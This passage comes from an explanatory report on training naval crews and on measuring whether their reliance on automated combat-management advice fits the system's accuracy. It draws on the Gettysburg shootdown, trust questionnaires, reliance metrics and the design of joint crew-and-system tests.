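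Suppose the TAO fires at the jet. At minute 20, the trainer had asked the watch whether IFF was working. The TAO said yes, but a console operator said that it had failed and that a reset had not fixed it. The debrief should then focus on why the TAO had not learned of the failure. More practice at judging unknown aircraft would not address the main problem.

Hawley and colleagues say that trainees recognise a scenario after they have used it about three times and start playing to beat it. At that rate, a crew that trains twice a month would need about eight scenarios a year. Trainers can make some of these by moving the faults in an existing scenario, for instance by making the contact at minute 14 a fishing boat and the one at minute 22 a real attacker.

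### Training after the Gettysburg shootdown

According to TWZ, investigators of the Gettysburg shootdown listed poor watchstander proficiency, both on the cruiser and across the force, as one of the circumstances. The captain lacked a good grasp of the situation, and the CIC team was "unable to help him regain it". The cruiser had returned to the Red Sea only three days before the shootdown and took no part in planning the strike.

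The Navy responded with 15 initiatives across its combat training organisation, led by its development centre for surface and mine warfare. The officer who announced them did not say what they were, and the Navy has not published results showing whether they work. Judging by the investigation, the most useful changes would be a joint exercise whenever a ship rejoins its group, and practice at reporting equipment faults and stopping an engagement. The Navy's research after the Vincennes had already recommended team training, so the harder problem may be getting busy ships to do it.

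Blaming training can also distract from bad equipment. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in buying and developing software contributed to several military accidents, including the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns.

The destroyer John McCain collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations also found problems with the ship's navigation software. In its review, the Navy said that designers tend to add automation without considering operators who are proficient on older equipment. Experienced operators may therefore need training after an update as much as new operators do. Better training could have led the Gettysburg's crew to report the IFF failures, but the software would still have needed repair.

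### How much manual practice is worth

In July 2026 Babick set out what a destroyer's executive officer should demand of onboard AI, and warned that sailors may lose the ability to work without it, as GPS eroded the skill of navigating by the stars within a generation. Babick wants AI tools to improve the crew's performance without leaving a gap when they fail. Before a ship adopts one, the executive officer should ask what manual process exists if it fails, whether the watch can work without it, and whether the crew still has the knowledge or it exists only in the tool. Sailors should also learn to ask what data produced a recommendation, how uncertain it is and what it left out.

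Babick has experience deploying AI on ships and works for EdgeRunner, an AI company that may benefit from the demand that such tools run without a network. The argument about training doesn't depend on that demand. It applies to tools that detect vessels or summarise logs, because people can also do those jobs by hand, though more slowly.

Manual practice does not suit missile defence as well. In the earlier example of 12 missiles arriving together, the crew had time to approve only eight engagements, even with the system doing the calculations. No amount of manual practice would have given them enough time. Hawley has warned about automation for decades, but he accepts that a saturation attack requires a lot of it, and that operators who trust it too little can hold it back when it is needed.

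Manual practice also takes time from other training. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that becoming an entry-level expert in any complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. At four hours a week, it would take 24 years. The estimate suggests that a course lasting a few weeks will not produce experts, but it comes from general research on expertise, so a navy should not treat it as a requirement for console operators.

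In 2006 American Patriot operators could qualify in eight or nine months, while their Israeli counterparts needed at least 31 months to qualify as tactical control officers and American air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40. This comparison does not prove that longer training prevents mistakes, because the Israelis also picked their best sergeants as officer candidates and the controllers had to pass selection tests.

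With limited hours, a ship should practise by hand the tasks that people could still finish in time.

| Task | Time available | What to practise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying an unknown aircraft 70 miles away | About ten minutes | Doing it by hand, often |
| Comparing tracks with another ship by voice | A few minutes | Doing it by hand, often |
| Choosing a weapon against one slower missile | About 40 seconds | Doing it by hand occasionally, to understand the proposals |
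| Scheduling shots against 12 missiles | About 40 seconds | Setting, limiting and stopping the automatic rule |

Operators can do some of this practice outside the operations room. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings describe a computer-based trainer for Patriot crews' decisions in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*. Drzymala and colleagues recommend that teams also talk through scenarios away from the equipment. An operator at a desk could identify ten recorded tracks from their height, speed and course in about ten minutes, and see immediately which identifications were wrong.

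## Measuring whether a crew's trust fits its system

After training, a navy still has to find out whether the crew accepts the combat management system's good advice and catches its bad advice. The easiest way is to ask operators how much they trust the system, but this measures only their attitude. To judge whether that trust is appropriate, the navy also needs to know how often the system is right and what operators do when it is wrong.

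### What the trust scales capture

| Scale | Items | What operators rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury's scale, from 2000 | 12 | Their general trust in an automated system |
| Purpose, process and performance scale | 15 | Why the system exists, how it works and how well it does |
| Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) | 9 | How well they understand the system and how well it performs |

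The first is the most common in research on AI. Its designers meant the 12 items to give a single score. But in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024), 1,485 people rated trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and their answers fitted two scores, one for trust and one for distrust, better than one. An operator with mixed feelings can score fairly high on both, and a single average would make that operator look indifferent.

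Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that works for the Pentagon, developed the TOAST questionnaire with military testing in mind. Wojton, Porter and colleagues checked it on military-affiliated and civilian samples. Operators rate nine statements from 1 to 7. Four are about understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five are about performance, such as "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds". Evaluators can use the separate scores to identify an operator who trusts the system's results without knowing how it produces them. But operators rate their own understanding, so one who has never heard of an IFF fault may sincerely claim to know the system's limits.

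### Trust scores and behaviour

Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tested whether TOAST scores predict behaviour. They had 294 online workers sort bullets from empty casings using software that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. In the last part, participants chose whether to hand over four decisions at a time to the software, with a penalty for mistakes that varied from 1 to 100 points. Their trust scores had almost no correlation (r = −0.03) with how strongly the penalty affected their choices. Trust also fell during this part among people with the 90% version, although its accuracy had not changed. The result is a reason not to use a TOAST score to predict behaviour, although the participants were not crews and a reaction to penalties is only one aspect of reliance.

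In a US Army study, *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) gave 22 trained drone operators a one-hour simulated mission with software that pointed out possible armoured vehicles. The software's alerts were false 10% of the time for half the operators and 30% of the time for the rest. Two trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. Answers to a single question, about whether operators believed the system over themselves when unsure, did differ, but the study asked so many questions that this could be chance. With 11 people in each group, the study could only have detected a large difference. Still, a navy that tested a similar number of operators with these questionnaires could easily fail to notice that one version of its software gave alerts that were false three times as often as another's.

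Higher trust does not guarantee better decisions. In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023), 177 specialists used AI tools to match faces or summarise documents. Versions built to score well on a checklist for trustworthy AI generally did so, and checklist ratings were closely related to trust, but people did not necessarily perform better with those versions.

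### Four measures of behaviour

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance of right advice | The share of right recommendations that the crew accepts | A crew that accepts everything scores 100% |
| Rejection of wrong advice | The share of wrong recommendations that the crew rejects | A crew that rejects everything scores 100% |
| Checking | The share of recommendations for which an operator looks at other evidence before deciding | The operator may look at the altitude without taking it in, or check only the easy tracks |
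| Time to intervene | The time from the first sign of an error to the order that corrects it | The average leaves out errors that nobody corrected |

The first two measures can only be interpreted together. They also exclude threats that the system fails to report, because the crew has no recommendation to accept or reject. Testers have to count separately how many of those threats the crew finds.

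An operator who opens every readout for every track may run out of time, so more checking is not always better. The useful comparison is how much operators check in different conditions. If the system is much less reliable near the coast, they should check more there.

The share of errors that a crew corrects while a correction is still useful is a better measure than its average time to intervene, because the average leaves out errors the crew never notices. A crew that corrected eight of ten wrong labels in an average of 20 seconds and never noticed the other two would have a good average, even though two labels stayed wrong.

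### Two crews with the same trust score

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, each either "hostile" or "not hostile", and 80 are right. Crew A accepts all of them. Crew B accepts 76 of the 80 right ones and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted | 80 of 80 (100%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0 of 20 (0%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
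| Overrides | 0 | 18 |
| Right decisions | 80 | 90 |
| TOAST: understanding, total of 4 items | 20 | 25 |
| TOAST: performance, total of 5 items | 30 | 25 |
| TOAST: average of all 9 items | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Both crews could easily report the same overall trust. Crew A has noticed no errors, so it rates the system's performance highly. Crew B has noticed 14 and rates performance lower, but it is more confident that it understands the system. Their separate scores for performance and understanding differ here, but would match if Crew A also overrated its understanding and Crew B rated performance a little higher. In the drone experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, two groups similarly reported almost equal trust but treated wrong advice differently.

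*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that when there are only two choices and the advice is fixed, the number of right decisions measures appropriate reliance. A crew can then be right only by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. With more choices, a crew can correctly reject "hostile" for a neutral aircraft and then wrongly choose "friendly".

Counting right decisions also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Crew B makes 14 fewer wrong acceptances than Crew A but four more wrong rejections, so it does better unless a wrong rejection is more than 3.5 times (14/4) as bad as a wrong acceptance. A wrong rejection could be that much worse if the four rejected recommendations were warnings of real missiles.

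The number of overrides alone is a poor measure of whether a crew's trust fits its system. A third crew that overrode 18 recommendations at random would on average reject 14.4 right ones and 3.6 wrong ones, and get only about 69 decisions right.

### Whether the advice changed anything

Crew B's 95% acceptance of correct advice does not show how much the advice helped, because the crew might have reached many of the same answers alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two measures that use the operator's first answer, given before the advice appears. Relative AI reliance is how often the operator switched to the system's answer when the first answer was wrong and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the operator kept the first answer when it was right and the system was wrong.

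Suppose Crew B's first answers were right on 68 of the 80 tracks that the system got right and 16 of the 20 that it got wrong, for a total of 84 without help. After seeing the system's advice, the crew corrected eight of its 12 mistakes on the first group (67%) and kept 14 of its 16 right answers on the second (88%). Its final total was 84 + 8 − 2 = 90. If Crew A, which said it trusted the system, had started with the same 84 right answers, accepting all the advice would have reduced its total to 80, four fewer than without help.

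When the system's answer is a number, such as the probability that a track is hostile, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as how far people move towards the system's answer. An operator who starts at 30%, sees the system's 80% and settles on 60% has moved three-fifths of the way. Whether that was wise depends on how closely the system's percentages have matched the share of tracks that turned out to be hostile.

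Asking operators for a first answer before showing the advice can itself reduce overreliance, as described earlier, and at sea the proposal may already be on the screen. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also describes a method that avoids both problems by comparing people who receive advice with others who judge the same cases without it. If 40% of unaided crews disagree with a "hostile" label but only 10% of crews who see the label do, disagreement is about three-quarters lower than it would be without the label. This figure is an average across crews, so it cannot show which crew was too easily persuaded.

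Researchers have mostly tried these measures on novices, who took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. A navy can use the measures' definitions, but it should not treat the scores from those studies as a standard for trained operators.

### Testing the crew and the system together

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells operational testers of AI-enabled systems to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. It sets no number of trials and does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) excludes software that only follows written rules, because ordinary software tests apply to it. However, a crew can overtrust a written rule as easily as a learned model, so a joint test should include both.

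The guidebook recommends judging the quality of training by testing representative personnel, not engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. For a ship, that means taking operators from ordinary watches, including some who have just qualified. Some runs should come late in a long watch. In the Army drone study, trust in the better software and trust in the worse software differed most among the most tired operators, though the groups were tiny.

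Every crew tested should receive the briefing it would get in service. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which people who knew a combat identification aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not. If only some crews hear the system's error rate, the test will partly measure the effect of the briefing.

Testers should then choose scenarios for each kind of condition the ship may fight in, and run the same tracks with the system alone, the crew alone, and both together. The invented results below show the number of correct labels out of 100.

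| Condition | System alone | Crew alone | Crew with system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open ocean, all sensors working | 95 | 85 | 96 |
| Near the coast | 80 | 84 | 90 |
| Near the coast, with jamming | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Average | 78 | 83 | 85 |

On average, the crew does best with the system, but under jamming it would do better without it, because the crew still accepts too many wrong labels. Reporting only the bottom row would hide that the crew's trust is least appropriate under jamming. The crew needs either more practice under jamming or an order to stop using automatic identification in those conditions.

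Crews that have seen the tracks once may remember them, so testers should either use different crews with and without the system, or have each crew work both ways, with half starting with the system and half without it. Testers also have to keep the scenarios secret. The manual requires them to withhold test data for independent testing, and crews should not see the planted errors beforehand either.

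Most of these runs have to be simulated because it would be unsafe to label a real airliner hostile to see whether a crew will fire. In a guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense (2025) recommends combining live tests on real equipment, virtual tests with people in simulators, and constructive tests with computer-generated forces. Live runs are still needed to check whether the simulated sensors and data links fail as the real ones do.

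### Enough trials to find rare failures

If a crew misses a fraction p of the system's errors, the chance that a test with n independent errors reveals at least one miss is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a crew misses one error in 100, a test must include about 300 errors to have a 95% chance of recording at least one miss. If one recommendation in 50 is wrong, as might be the case at sea, the test needs about 15,000 recommendations. If errors are planted in 20 of every 100 recommendations, it needs about 1,500.

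Frequent errors in test runs, as in training, can make crews more suspicious than usual, so some runs should have errors at the usual rate or none. If a crew catches a much larger share of errors when they are frequent, the higher score reflects how it behaves when it expects errors.

The 300 errors can come from several crews, but the result then describes the group. A single crew that catches all 20 of its planted errors could plausibly miss up to about 14% of such errors in the long run. For Crew B, which caught 14 of 20, the true catch rate could be from about 46% to 88%. A difference of one or two errors is therefore too small for a captain to rank one crew above another.

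### Monitoring at sea

On deployment, the system can log each override with the recommendation, the time, the sensor status and the operator's reason. Someone can add the track's true identity later if it becomes known.

A low override rate is not reliable evidence of success. Suppose overrides fall from 18 to five per 100 recommendations over six months. The system may have improved, or the ship may have moved to waters where threats are easier to assess. The operators may also have stopped checking the recommendations or become too busy to disagree. Overriding may also take more effort than accepting, such as six clicks instead of one. If captains start to judge operators by their override rate, the operators will also have a reason to change it.

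The log is least informative about the wrong recommendations a crew accepted, which are the errors that matter most. Crews investigate recommendations they doubt, so they often learn whether an override was right, but they seldom recheck what they accepted. Crew B's log would show 18 overrides, 14 of them right, but would not identify the six wrong recommendations the crew accepted. An analyst ashore could look for such errors by rechecking a random sample of accepted recommendations. If 7% were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain three or four wrong ones on average. The analyst will be able to confirm airliners more often than unidentified boats, so even this sample may make the system look better than it is.

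Fault reports at watch handover are another measure, and the captain can compare them with the system's own record of failures and resets. An empty handover sheet is reassuring only if that record is empty too. On the Gettysburg, five IFF resets in five hours went unreported up the chain of command. Reports may rise after the captain asks for them because operators are speaking up more, even if the equipment is no worse.

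Real errors and attacks are too rare to show how well one crew rejects wrong advice, so the ship also needs regular drills with planted errors. The drills must run in a training mode that cannot put false tracks into the live picture or fire weapons. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns that people often become less engaged in their work as AI takes over tasks, and suggests evaluating both the people and the system after it enters service.

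Questionnaires are useful as a quick warning. If one watch's distrust score rises sharply while the others' stay level, somebody should ask that watch what it has seen before trying to restore its trust, because it may have been the first to notice a fault.

### Retesting after an update

A crew whose reliance suits one version of the software may make fewer right decisions than the next version would alone. Suppose an update raises the system's accuracy from 80% to 95%, and Crew B goes on accepting 95% of right advice and rejecting 70% of wrong advice. Out of 100 recommendations, it will accept 90.25 of the 95 right ones and reject 3.5 of the five wrong ones. That gives about 94 right decisions, compared with 95 for the system alone.

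With these habits, the crew adds to the system's accuracy only while it rejects more wrong advice than right advice. If a is the share of advice that is right, this requires

0.7(1 − a) > 0.05a

which holds while a is below about 93%. The crew's checks may still be worthwhile above that level, because some errors are worse than others. At 95%, the crew rejects 4.75 right recommendations for every 3.5 wrong ones, so its overrides do more good than harm if a wrong acceptance is at least 1.4 times as bad as a wrong rejection. For a label that could lead the ship to fire on an airliner, it probably is.

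Each update therefore needs a new joint test, which can be shorter than the first if it concentrates on tracks that the old and new versions label differently. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems also recommends setting performance thresholds that trigger intervention. A navy might commit before the release to retraining any crew that catches fewer than half of the planted errors, and to going back to the old version if crews in general do worse with the new one. If it waits until the results are in, it may be tempted to lower the threshold to keep the update.
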